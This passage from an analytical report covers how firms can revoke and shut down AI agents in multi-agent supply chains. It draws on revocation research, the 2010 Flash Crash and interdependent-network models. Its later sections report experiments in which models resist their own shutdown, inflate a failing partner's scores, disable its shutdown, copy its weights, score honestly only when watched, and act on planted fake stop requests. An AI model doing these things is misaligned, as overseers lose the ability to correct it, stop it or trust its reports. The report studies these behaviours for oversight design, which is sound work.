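| 5 | Disable the triggers and schedules | Revoke access and stop the agent |
| Result | A truck comes on Thursday | No truck comes |

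In the first order, the freight agent receives no signal for two hours during the briefing, so it books the usual truck. When the jam maker withdraws the instruction an hour later, the new booking already exists. Revoking the purchasing agent's key makes no difference, because the haulier has already accepted the instruction. The jam maker's own computers show no running agent and a cancelled delivery, so only the haulier's schedule would show that the truck is still booked.

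### Proving that the work has stopped

The independent verifier should not rely on the software that carried out the shutdown. Lu wants the verifier's criteria and evidence protected from both that software and the agents. This is feasible because checking whether a process is running is much easier than doing the process's work.

Zhu and Wang show that an agent's action can still go ahead after a controller has received a successful reply to its cancellation request, revoked the agent's access token and seen the agent's process end. If another company's queue has already accepted a message from the agent, a worker there can still turn a reservation into a firm booking. In their small simulation, cancelling a task did not stop an action that was already scheduled, and neither did withdrawing permission only at its source. The action failed only when the system receiving it also refused the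 withdrawn permission. For the jam maker, this means the haulier's booking system has to reject requests that rely on that permission, whichever agent sends them.

Checking each company separately can miss a message in transit. The freight agent may report that it has nothing waiting to send to the second haulier, then send a request a moment later. If the second haulier reported an empty inbox just before the request arrived, both reports were true, but a booking is still live. The two companies can catch this by numbering their messages and checking that each one sent has a matching record of what happened to it.

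Besides "stopped" and "still running", the verifier also needs a third answer for when evidence is missing or contradictory. Zhu and Wang call it "indeterminate" and don't let a time-out change it to "stopped". This answer is likely when agents from different companies communicate through A2A, because a client sees only what the other agent returns. Two hauliers could send the jam maker identical replies when only one of them still had a truck booked. Whether the haulier has to open its records depends on contract and authority.

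Stopping every agent further down the graph would be clearer, but it would also disrupt shipments for the freight agent's other customers. Supplier A's sales agent might also have authorised Thursday's collection, to clear space in its warehouse. *VERA* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), a proposal for revoking permissions between agents, covers cases where an agent has authority from several sources and loses one of them. It would let the collection go ahead only if Supplier A's permission were sufficient by itself and the haulier recorded that the job now relied on it. Otherwise, the haulier could keep acting on the jam maker's withdrawn permission while attributing the job to Supplier A.

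### Why a withdrawn permission may still work

Reid and colleagues use a hypothetical case to illustrate the delay in revocation. A company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Partway through a negotiation that lasts several days, the person in charge realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and changes it in the company's access system. The agent checked its limit only once, at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The seller's agent has no reason to suspect a problem, and the company's practical option is to use the marketplace's dispute process.

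Changing the number in one system did not change the authority the agent was acting on. Reid and colleagues recommend that the agent confirm its authority immediately before committing to a deal, and that the marketplace allow a cooling-off period. The check has to come at the last moment because, if the agent checks at 12:00 and signs at 12:05, a change at 12:02 has no effect.

Khan puts the check outside the agent, in a gate that every action must pass through before it takes effect. Once somebody cancels a run, the gate blocks any further actions from that run. It blocked all the violations Khan had measured in the six frameworks and added about a millisecond per action. However, it works only if every action goes through it. If the price watcher can reach Supplier A's website directly, the gate can't block the order.

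Commercial products have similar limits. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft. It can halt a single request, an agent or a whole company account, then block the agent's credentials. The company claims that the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it. Blocking credentials can prevent new bookings, but it wouldn't cancel one the haulier had already accepted.

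### Undeclared dependence

A shutdown plan covers only the dependencies somebody knows about. Suppose the purchasing agent writes a file each night listing the next day's deliveries. An engineer has the factory's label printer use the file to decide how many labels to print, and nobody tells the purchasing team. If the firm removes the agent after it has listed Monday's deliveries, the file stops changing and the printer keeps printing labels for those deliveries all week.

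This is undeclared dependence, in which a system relies on an output that nobody recorded as an input. The idea comes from a 2015 paper on machine-learning systems by Sculley and others at Google, which described "undeclared consumers" that use a model's predictions without its owners' knowledge. Agents make the problem harder to control because they can choose new inputs as they work. A program usually reads another system's file because a programmer wrote it to do so, but an agent may find the file in a shared folder and start using it because it seems useful.

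The nearest real case comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. Reid and colleagues describe four agents, including OpenAI's o3 and two of Anthropic's Claude models, that were organising an event in mid-2025. o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that found it took it as proof that the list existed. The four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them there wasn't one.

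Nothing showed where the file had come from, so other agents relied on it without knowing that its source was a mistake. Stopping o3 on the second day would probably not have ended the search, because the file and the other agents' memories would have remained. The case is useful evidence about agents from different makers, but it concerns a false input rather than the loss of a useful one. It doesn't show how often removing an agent breaks something nobody knew was connected to it.

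Better evidence may be slow to appear. Reid and colleagues note that public databases mostly record harms that have already made the news, and that companies rarely report the subtler failures they find internally. A failure like a label printer wasting a few thousand labels is therefore unlikely to be recorded.

Public tools could create the same kind of dependence on a larger scale. The operator of a shared tool server often doesn't know which agents will connect to it. Reid and colleagues cite research by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that the share of agent tools on MCP servers showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. Agents may therefore come to rely on tools that other agents wrote, without anyone on either side knowing about the connection.

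### Designing agents so that they can be removed

Permissions that expire unless renewed deal with part of the problem automatically. If a permission lasts *T* and the firm stops renewing it at a random moment, it remains usable for *T*/2 on average and *T* at most. A one-hour permission would remain usable for 30 minutes on average.

Delegation can lengthen the delay. Suppose the purchasing agent renews its one-hour permission just before the firm withdraws it. Just before that permission expires, the agent gives the freight agent a new one-hour permission, and the freight agent does the same for the second haulier's agent just before its own expires. The last permission expires three hours after the withdrawal. If no permission can outlast the one it came from, all of them expire within an hour of the withdrawal.

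Shortening permissions from an hour to a minute cuts the average wait for expiry to 30 seconds, but it requires 60 times as many renewals. A two-minute fault in the renewal service would then stop every agent, including those working properly. Checking each permission when it is used avoids the wait, but *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) notes that the check adds network delay to every transaction. In one of the designs it considers, the delay grows with the length of the delegation chain. Expiry also doesn't cancel a booking the haulier has already accepted. Reid and colleagues suggest giving the agents a limited lifespan too, so that a forgotten sub-agent eventually shuts down.

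A register of dependencies makes the first step of a shutdown much more reliable. It should record the readers of each output as well as its writer, since people usually forget the readers. If the jam maker had required every program to register before opening the delivery file, the label printer would have been on the list.

Zhan and colleagues found that Airlock's recording made workflows take 0.7% to 4.5% longer, a small delay when the agents do substantial work. But all the records went to one coordinator, which did not scale well. With 63 simulated sites, the records arrived 52 to 91 seconds late, and only 1 of 22 runs avoided further faulty actions after the alarm. Airlock reported the other runs as unresolved rather than successful, but the faulty actions had still happened.

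A register can also include too much. Unless an agent declares which inputs it used, Airlock treats every input the agent received as used, so a shutdown may interrupt work that the fault did not affect. When the agents belong to different companies, a complete register would also reveal commercial information. In the jar order, it would show each glassworks which other customers were competing for the same trucks.

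Fixed message formats make an agent easier to replace, because a new agent or an employee can take over a form with less trouble than a long conversation. Each booking could carry an order number, the name of the principal, an expiry date and the number of the request that led to it. The jam maker could then ask both hauliers to cancel every booking that resulted from order 4172, without searching their messages for anything that seemed related.

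The firms have to agree on the fields, though, and keep their software compatible whenever one of them changes. A form handles exceptions badly. A driver may need to know that the side gate is open only when the loading bay is full, and if the form has no place for this, somebody will put it in a free-text note that the next system can't interpret. Even with a common format, the firms may mean different things by "cancelled".

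The most direct way to test whether an agent can be removed is to remove it. Reid and colleagues recommend deliberately making agents unavailable, delaying replies and corrupting messages to see whether the rest of the system contains the fault or makes it worse. These tests can uncover dependencies that no register lists, but they can also cause a wider failure, so early rehearsals should be run in a test environment.

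The number of tests grows quickly as agents are added. With the four agents in the jar order, there are 4 ways to remove one agent and 6 ways to remove two. With 20 agents, there are 20 ways to remove one and 190 ways to remove two. Each test also needs repeating, because agents don't behave identically each time. If removing a particular pair causes a failure in 5% of runs, a 95% chance of seeing that failure at least once takes 59 runs, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Testing all 190 pairs that thoroughly would take 11,210 runs.

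A test environment also needs the other firms' agents. Reid and colleagues suggest joint exercises, or simulated counterparts if the real agents are unavailable, but a simulated freight agent will have only the dependencies the jam maker thought to include. The jam maker would learn more from a live rehearsal in a quiet week, with spare jars in the warehouse and an employee placing the orders. One day without the purchasing agent would probably be enough to expose the label printer's dependence on it, but the rehearsal would have to last a month to find a program that reads the delivery file monthly.

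## Can cutting a connection cause a wider failure?

If the jam maker rehearses removing an agent in a quiet week, with spare jars in the warehouse, the removal does limited damage. In an emergency, there may be no spare jars, and cutting the agent off could do more harm than its mistakes. Cutting a connection can stop a failure from spreading to another part of a system, but it can also cut off something that part needs.

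Two bodies of work from outside AI bear on this dilemma: the mathematics of interdependent networks and the record of automated trading in financial markets. Hammond and colleagues cite both when they warn that errors acceptable in isolation could compound in a network of agents.

### Two networks that need each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks that depend on each other in this way. Each has the same large number of nodes, joined at random by links, and every node has one partner in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the main connected group in its own network. Removing some nodes at random makes their partners fail too, so both networks lose links and start to break up.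 Nodes cut off from the main group in one network bring down their partners in the other, which breaks up further, and so on.

Let k be the average number of links a node has within its own network, p the share of nodes that survive the first removal, and P the share still working at the end. In a single network, a surviving node works if at least one of its links leads to the working group. It has kP such links on average, and the chance of having at least one is 1 − e^(−kP), so

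P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

With two dependent networks, a node needs such a link in both. The links in one network are independent of those in the other, so the chance is squared:

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

Writing u for kP and rearranging gives

single network: pk = u / (1 − e^(−u))

dependent pair: pk = u / (1 − e^(−u))²

The first expression falls towards 1 as u shrinks to zero. A single network therefore keeps a working group as long as p is above 1/k, and the group shrinks to nothing as p approaches that threshold. The second expression has a minimum of 2.4554, at u = 1.2564. The pair therefore keeps a working group only if p is at least 2.4554/k, and at that threshold a share of 1.2564/k of the nodes still works. Below it, the only solution is zero, and the whole group fails.

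With four links per node, a single network keeps a large connected part until 75% of its nodes are removed (p = 0.25). The dependent pair collapses after losing only about 39% (p just below 0.614). Just before the collapse, 31% of the pair's nodes still work, compared with about 54% in a single network that has lost the same 39%. These thresholds match those Buldyrev and colleagues derive, although their abstract prints the constant as 2.445.

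The collapse is abrupt in the sense that a tiny extra loss causes it, but it can take many rounds. If 40% of the nodes are removed, the formulas give a working share of 53% after the first round of failures, 43% after the second and 39% after the third. By the eighth round, the share is about 30% and falling by less than 1.5 percentage points a round. The fall then speeds up until nothing works, though somebody watching the slowdown might have thought the damage had almost stopped.

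More links within each network make the pair sturdier. With eight links per node instead of four, the pair can lose 69% of its nodes. Reducing the dependence that makes the pair fragile should also help. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) models pairs in which only some nodes depend on a partner. When every node in the second network depends on the first, but fewer than about 21% of the first network's nodes depend on the second, failures still pass back and forth, and the second network shrinks steadily instead of collapsing at once.

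That relief depends on how the nodes are linked. In *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012), nodes sit on two grids and link only to their neighbours, and any dependence between the grids makes the collapse abrupt. A single grid falls apart after losing about 41% of its nodes, and a fully dependent pair after losing 17%. Real systems have ordinary links between networks as well as dependencies. *Percolation in Interdependent and Interconnected Networks* (2011) finds that such systems can fail with a sudden drop followed by a gradual decline.

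### What the model leaves out

None of these percentages applies directly to AI agents. The thresholds are sharp only in very large networks, and the jar order has four agents. The model also gives each node one fixed partner, whereas a purchasing agent that loses its haulier can look for another, which makes real systems sturdier than the model. But hundreds of agents may depend on a single payment service or model provider, which makes them more fragile. An agent cut off from the largest group may also keep working with the few partners it has left.

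The most important difference is that a failed node in the model stops, while a faulty agent may keep sending plausible messages. The model's links never carry anything harmful, so cutting one can never help. Among agents, cutting links helps against a malicious command that spreads from one agent to the next. If the number of copies doubles at every step when each copy has 200 readers, reducing the readers to 50 makes the command die out, but the other 150 agents also miss every useful post.

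The model implies that a firm can keep a connection while depending on it less. The jam factory's purchasing agent can still use the freight agent every week, but if an employee can also book a truck by telephone, the firm can cut the link between the two agents at any time without stopping the filling line.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC. Investors were already nervous about European debt. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. A program set the pace of the sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless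 of price or time.

The likely first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very rapidly and rarely hold more than a few thousand contracts. They soon sold much of what they had bought. Their trading raised the volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster.

A simplified version shows how such a feedback loop can run away. Suppose other business accounts for B contracts a minute, and each contract the fund sells changes hands m more times. If Vₜ is the volume in minute t, then

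Vₜ₊₁ = B + 0.09(1 + m)Vₜ

Volume settles at 1.1 times B with no resales and at about 2.2 times B with five resales per contract. With 11, it grows by at least 8% every minute for as long as the fund keeps selling. Testing either program alone would not reveal the problem, because it lies in how each responds to the other.

In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45 p.m., high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 E-Mini contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The value of waiting offers to buy E-Minis fell to less than 1% of its morning level, and the price dropped 1.7% in about 15 seconds.

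At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that this kind of pause begins when a chain of automatic sell orders is about to push the price beyond a set range, which was 6 index points for the E-Mini. During the pause, traders can submit, change and cancel orders, but no trades take place. The market then reopens with an auction, as it does at the start of each day. Traders therefore stayed connected to the exchange and could use the five seconds to offer better prices.

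When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The fund's program, which had started the trouble, kept selling until about 2:51 p.m., so the recovery did not depend on stopping it. The timing strongly suggests that the pause helped, but we can't tell from one event what would have happened without it.

In the stock market, other pauses made matters worse. Many trading firms had built their systems to stop automatically after a large price move so that people could check what was happening. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, but many systems stopped at about the same time. Some firms then withdrew completely, and sellers in some stocks could find almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier, including some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges and the brokers' regulator later cancelled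 these trades.

Routing around a slow exchange also caused trouble. The Trade reports that when the New York Stock Exchange switched to a slower mode, electronic exchanges ignored its prices and sent orders elsewhere, where the offers quickly ran out. The other exchanges were running but could not absorb the extra orders.

### What remains disputed about the crash

Regulators put the fund's program at the start of the chain of events, but the fund was not the only seller. By 2:45 p.m., its program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Over the same 13 minutes, investors reducing their holdings, rather than trading in and out, sold more than 80,000 in total, while investors adding to theirs bought only about 50,000.

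Researchers also disagree about the high-frequency traders. Using records of every E-Mini account, Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders behaved the same way during the crash as on the three days before it. In a May 2014 version of the paper, they concluded that the traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by demanding to trade ahead of others. The abstract of the published version reports only the unchanged pattern. The traders could have contributed without changing their behaviour, because behaviour that is harmless on an ordinary day can do damage when buyers are scarce. High-frequency traders and market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

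Sources disagree even about what kind of orders the fund placed. Kirilenko and colleagues report that Nanex, a market data company, claims the fund never placed orders designed to trade immediately, whereas Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were. Easley and others found signs of abnormal trading in the hours before the sale began, which suggests that the market was already fragile.

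The dispute suggests that failures involving AI agents will be hard to trace to particular agents. Investigators had time-stamped records of every trade, with an identifier for each account, and still disagree about how much each participant contributed. Separately built agents that trade across several companies' systems will usually leave much poorer records.

### What a circuit breaker measures

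The five-second pause was a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically slows or halts activity when a measurement crosses a threshold. A circuit breaker can detect only problems that affect what it measures. The table applies three rules to the events of 6 May 2010, although only the first triggered a halt that day.

| Rule | What it measures | Effect on 6 May 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| E-Mini pause | Whether waiting orders are about to push the price outside a set range | Paused trading for five seconds |
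| Single-stock pause, introduced after the crash | A price move of more than 10% in five minutes | Would have paused the worst-hit stocks but not the E-Mini, which fell by just over 5% in four and a half minutes |
| Market-wide halt, as used in 2020 | A 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close | Would probably have halted all trading, since indices already down by over 4% fell by a further 5–6% |

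The source for the second rule is the transcript of a CFTC committee meeting. According to the transcript, the rule began with the S&P 500 and later covered more stocks and several hundred funds. The source for the third is Shearman & Sterling's *Preparing for Market Disruption Circuit Breakers and Discretionary Trading Halts* (2020).

Evidence that circuit breakers calm markets is mixed. Data from Japan's exchanges suggest that short pauses attract new buyers and sellers, and that they help rarely traded stocks most. They help less with volatile stocks that have recently lost value, especially when the whole market is falling, which is when regulators most want them to work. Data from the London Stock Exchange suggest that suspending a stock may not improve trading in it but can keep trouble from spreading to other stocks. The London finding is more relevant to connected agents, because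 a firm that cuts a link mainly wants to protect the rest of the system.

Prices can keep falling after a trading halt. According to the CFA Institute, the E-Mini reached its limit of 5% below the previous close on 24 August 2015, and trading stopped from 9:25 to 9:30 a.m. The largest fund tracking the same index opened at 9:30, 5.2% down, and was 7.8% down five minutes later. By 9:40, it had climbed back above its opening price. In 2020, the market-wide circuit breaker halted trading four times by 23 March, so the first halt did not end the selling. But investors were reacting to a pandemic, which gave them a good reason to sell even after a halt. Neither case shows how far prices would have fallen without one.

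A circuit breaker can also speed up the fall it is meant to stop, because traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it begins. Suppose a stock trades at 94, with a halt at 93. A trader expects the price to reopen at 90 if the halt happens and to recover to 95 if it does not. Selling now is better if the chance of a halt is above 20%, because at 20% the expected price is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 95 = 94. Each trader who sells early pushes the price closer to 93, which makes a halt more likely and gives the others a stronger reason to sell.

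Economic theory doesn't settle which effect is larger. Kyle argued in 1988 that suspensions calm a market, while Subrahmanyam argued in 1994 that price limits can make a fall worse. The rush is probably larger when traders can easily predict the halt. A five-second pause triggered by waiting orders gives them little time to react, but they may watch prices approach a public 7% threshold for hours.

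### Could circuit breakers work among language-model agents?

Markets where AI agents buy supplies may need circuit breakers too. IT Brew's *The flash crash of 2010 offers warning as AI automates* (2025) gives the example of a program that orders 12 months of stock from the cheapest vendor, causing a surge in demand that could affect prices. Atanasoff, quoted in the article, says such marketplaces have no circuit breakers. An automatic rule is attractive because oversight could become overloaded faster than people can intervene, which is one of the failures Reid and colleagues examine.

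A stock exchange has a price, a volume and a list of waiting orders, all in one place and one format. Agents send each other text across many systems, so the operator of a purchasing portal would first have to find numbers that change before the harm occurs.

Messages per completed delivery would be more informative than the total number of messages, because busy agents may be achieving nothing. The regulators gave a similar warning after the Flash Crash, that high trading volume does not reliably mean a market can absorb more orders. If messages per delivery rose from 20 to 2,000, the agents would probably be passing the same problem around, much as the high-frequency traders passed contracts to each other.

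A fall in spare capacity may give an earlier warning. By 2:30 p.m. on the day of the crash, before the fund had sold anything, the value of waiting offers to buy E-Minis had fallen by 55%, from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. In the jar trade, the equivalents are free trucks and unsold jars. The portal could watch for orders rising while both run low, but the haulier and the glassworks may not want to reveal how many they have.

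A third useful number is the average number of new tasks each task creates. If it is above 1, the work grows by itself, so the breaker has to act quickly. If tasks double every minute, one task becomes about 1,000 in ten minutes, and about 32,000 if the breaker takes another five minutes to react.

The operator would also need to know how much these numbers vary in normal times. Jam makers may all order more jars when the strawberry harvest begins, and the operator would soon switch off a breaker that halted trade every June. The harm a halt would do matters just as much. A two-hour pause is harmless to a factory with two days of jars in stock, but it stops a factory with one hour's supply.

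Finally, researchers would have to measure how agents behave when they know about the breaker. A language model can read the portal's rules, so if orders stop once 80% of the week's jars are sold, every purchasing agent has a reason to order early and order too much. A useful experiment would give agents from several makers the same sudden shortage with no breaker, a known breaker and a hidden one, then compare total losses, including losses from legitimate orders that the halt delayed. Testing only copies of one model would not be enough, because they might all rush at once when a mixed group would not.

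### Cutting at once, slowly or with a replacement ready

A firm that finds a faulty agent can cut it off immediately, reduce its work gradually, or isolate it after starting a replacement. The choice depends on whether the agent's mistakes would do more harm than its absence.

Suppose the jam factory loses £400 an hour without a buyer, and an employee needs three hours to take over. If the purchasing agent wastes £50 an hour on surplus jars, cutting it off at once costs £1,200, while leaving it running until the employee is ready costs £150. If the agent is instead paying £2,000 an hour in fraudulent invoices, waiting costs £6,000, and cutting it off at once still costs £1,200. In general, an immediate cut is better when the agent does more harm per hour than losing the service would. It is also better when the harm is growing quickly or nobody can reverse it, because an early estimate of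 the hourly harm will then be too low.

A firm can immediately block some of an agent's actions and let the rest continue. The jam maker could block the agent's payments but let it keep booking trucks. The exchange similarly stopped trades but still accepted orders. In Zhan and colleagues' tests of faulty workflows, blocking only the routes to harmful actions left all the unaffected work running. A partial cut works only if the firm knows which actions are harmful.

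Cutting off an agent that others rely on can itself cause a shock. WatersTechnology's *Revisiting Circuit Breakers After Black Monday* argues that shutting down a market maker's systems can make things worse when a quick correction would have solved the problem. A market maker constantly offers to buy and sell, so shutting it down leaves other traders with fewer offers when they most need them.

Reducing a connection gradually suits cases where the harm is modest and the other parties need time to adjust. Suppose the jam maker buys 8,000 jars a week through Supplier A's faulty sales agent, and Supplier B can increase its weekly deliveries by 2,000 jars each week. If the jam maker leaves Supplier A at once, it is short of 6,000 jars in the first week, 4,000 in the second and 2,000 in the third, a total of 12,000. If it moves its orders only as fast as Supplier B can fill them, it is never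 short, but it buys those 12,000 jars through the faulty agent. The gradual switch is better if the agent's errors cost the firm less per jar than lost sales would.

The Flash Crash offers a rough comparison of fast and slow withdrawal. The fund's sale in May 2010 took 20 minutes. In a similar sale within the previous year, the same fund took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, and that sale didn't cause a crash. Speed was not the only difference, though. In the earlier sale, the fund combined manual trading with programs that considered price and time as well as volume, and in May the market was already under stress. The pace of a gradual reduction should therefore depend on the right signal. The jam maker should slow down if Supplier B starts missing deliveries. A program that moved orders faster whenever the suppliers exchanged more messages could repeat the fund's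 mistake.

Isolation with a replacement running is the best choice when the service is essential and the harm is slow enough to leave time to prepare. It costs more because the firm has to maintain two ways of doing the same job. Authority also has to pass from the agent to its replacement at a clear moment, or both may order Thursday's jars. The replacement needs enough capacity for the full load, which the alternative stock exchanges lacked in 2010. A second agent on the same model may repeat the first one's error, so an employee or a simple ordering program may be a safer substitute, even if slower.

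If the firm has no replacement and the harm is severe, it may have to combine the methods by blocking the harmful actions at once, keeping the essential ones under close supervision, and moving them across as a substitute becomes available. The jam maker, for example, could stop all payments immediately and have an employee approve each truck booking by hand. A factory that needs one delivery a week can tolerate a delay of several minutes for each approval. A trading firm that places thousands of orders a second could not approve each order by hand, so it has to build and test its replacement before anything goes wrong.

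## Do agents resist the shutdown of other agents?

Experiments suggest that other agents may interfere when a firm cuts off a faulty one, although firms usually assume they won't. Language models have kept working after being asked to stop, given a failing partner a passing mark to save it, and disabled the mechanism that would have switched the partner off.

Suppose the haulier asks its customers' agents to rate its freight agent, and will retire the freight agent if the ratings are too low. If the freight agent ignores the haulier's instruction to stop, it is resisting its own shutdown. If the jam maker's purchasing agent rates the freight agent higher than it deserves, one agent is protecting another. If the two keep exchanging bookings after both firms have told them to stop, they are acting together to stay connected. Evidence for one of these behaviours isn't evidence for the others,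 and there is much less evidence for joint action than for the other two.

### Agents and their own shutdown

In May 2025, Palisade Research tested whether several models would allow themselves to be shut down when told to. The Next Web's *Why the next AI safety problem is the conversation between models* reports that the Claude, Gemini and Grok models complied in all 100 runs. Three OpenAI models interfered with the shutdown at least once, and one of them, Codex-mini, did so in 12 of 100 runs.

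*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a larger, later test of 13 models. The models worked through a list of maths problems and had to request each new one. Partway through, they received a message that the next request would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else it had been asked to do.

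Even these instructions left some doubt about what a model should do, since the shutdown would happen only if the model kept requesting problems. When a Google DeepMind team explained this to three leading models, none resisted, even when the team said that the shutdown would wipe them and make way for a more capable system. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more after hearing that, so unclear instructions probably explain much of the original result.

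Newer models have been better at stopping when asked, provided they can tell who is asking. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) interrupted recorded work sessions with requests to stop and let seven models check whether each request carried their operator's signature. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to stop in 0.8% of cases on software repairs, 3.6% on command-line tasks, and 1.4% in sessions recorded with real developers.

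The team also ran smaller tests without signatures. Some of these had a fake request planted in a file or query result, and the right response was to carry on. The table shows the results for the command-line tasks.

| Model | Did not stop, signature available | Did not stop, no signature | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
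| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When requests were unsigned, the models that ignored the most genuine ones were also the hardest to fool with fake ones. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of unsigned requests but none of those with a signature it could check. Some of what looks like resistance is therefore caution about strangers, which a firm would want in an agent that reads other companies' messages.

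Caution doesn't explain all the failures, since 61% of those in the developer sessions came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models said that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Kimi K3 received a budget warning with an instruction to stop immediately, but treated it as a reason to apply its fix quickly. In a milder form of failure, which made up 18.5% of the developer-session failures, the model agreed to stop and then picked the option to postpone the shutdown.

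### Protecting a partner

Potter, Song and others at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz ran the best-known experiment on whether one agent will protect another. They tested seven models, listed by Kahn (2026) in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*: Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and three from Chinese companies, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7. Each model acted as a "critic" in a fictional company. It either evaluated another agent's work or managed the server that held the other agent's weights, the numbers that make up a model. Doing the job properly would lead to the other agent's shutdown. Nothing in the instructions suggested protecting the other agent.

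*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, varied how well the two agents had worked together. The critic saw a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a good partner, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for a bad one. This history appeared in a company file, in both the file and the critic's instructions, or in a stored memory. The partner's work was deliberately poor, so an honest critic could not pass it. The paper reports score inflation relative to a baseline so that ordinary marking errors don't count as protection.

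All seven models protected their partners to some extent, even bad partners, and did so more for partners they trusted. Gemini 3 Flash disabled a trusted partner's shutdown in 99.7% of runs, and Gemini 3 Pro moved a trusted partner's weights to safety in up to 97% of runs. Some models scored their partners accurately when they believed people were watching and inflated the scores when they didn't. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly, calling the shutdown unethical and asking for an appeals process. An open refusal still blocks the shutdown, but the principal knows about it.

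The replication covered five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and partner. The models again protected trusted partners more in most scenarios. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original rates, but Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it repeated its own Gemini 3 Flash test unchanged, possibly because Google had updated the model. The 99.7% figure is therefore an unreliable estimate of how Gemini 3 Flash behaves now.

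It is less clear whether the pattern extends to separately built agents. SSON's *Where Control Breaks in Multi-Agent AI Systems* quotes reasoning in which both Gemini models call the partner "Agent Gemini 2", so they probably treated it as another Gemini model. Neither Kahn nor the replication reports a comparison between partners from the same maker and partners from different makers.

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested whether five models act with consideration for other models, for example by supporting one that expresses distress. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more consideration for their own model family than for others. The experiment did not involve a shutdown, so it is only a hint that the purchasing agent might do less for a freight agent built on another company's model.

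### Do agents act together to stay connected?

In the scenarios the replication describes, the partner is a set of stored answers, a trust score and a file of weights. It does nothing to help the tested agent save it, so these experiments can't show agents acting together.

A study by the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford comes closer. *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (etailment, 2026) reports that groups of agents, tested across 17 models, sabotaged the shutdown of one of their members in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. The agents had no task to finish and were only meant to explore their surroundings. Sabotage was more common in larger groups and when the shutdown seemed final, and less common when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger to the others.

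Press accounts differ on whose shutdown the agents resisted. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* (2026), which names Thilo Hagendorff as the Stuttgart researcher, describes the agents as sabotaging their own shutdown, whereas etailment describes them as saving another agent. Neither makes clear whether any group mixed models from different makers.

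The effect of group size is also weaker evidence of teamwork than it seems. If each agent independently interferes with probability s, the chance that at least one of n agents does so is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If each agent independently has a 10% chance of interfering with a shutdown, the chance that at least one interferes is 27% for three agents and 41% for five, even if they never communicate. To show coordination, researchers would have to find agents interfering more often than this calculation predicts, or trace one agent's action to another's message.

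Agents may also resist their own shutdown more when they have a partner. In the California experiment, Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of runs when a partner was present and 1% when it was alone. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its partner would lose a companion if it were shut down. This links self-protection to a relationship, but only one agent was acting. OpenAI's agents did act together on their message boards and on the German wiki, but mainly to get help with their tests rather than to keep each other running.

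### Does resistance follow from having a goal?

According to a long-standing argument, almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't pursue the goal once switched off. The same reasoning applies to partners. If the freight agent helps the purchasing agent get jars delivered, the purchasing agent has a reason to keep the freight agent running.

Thorstad examines a formal version of the argument by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Thornley considers an agent's own shutdown, but the calculation can be adapted to a partner. Let U be how good the outcome is for the agent's goals if the partner keeps running, and P how good it is if the partner is shut down. Let g be the chance of shutdown if the agent does nothing, and f the smaller chance if it interferes. The expected values are

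do nothing: gP + (1 − g)U

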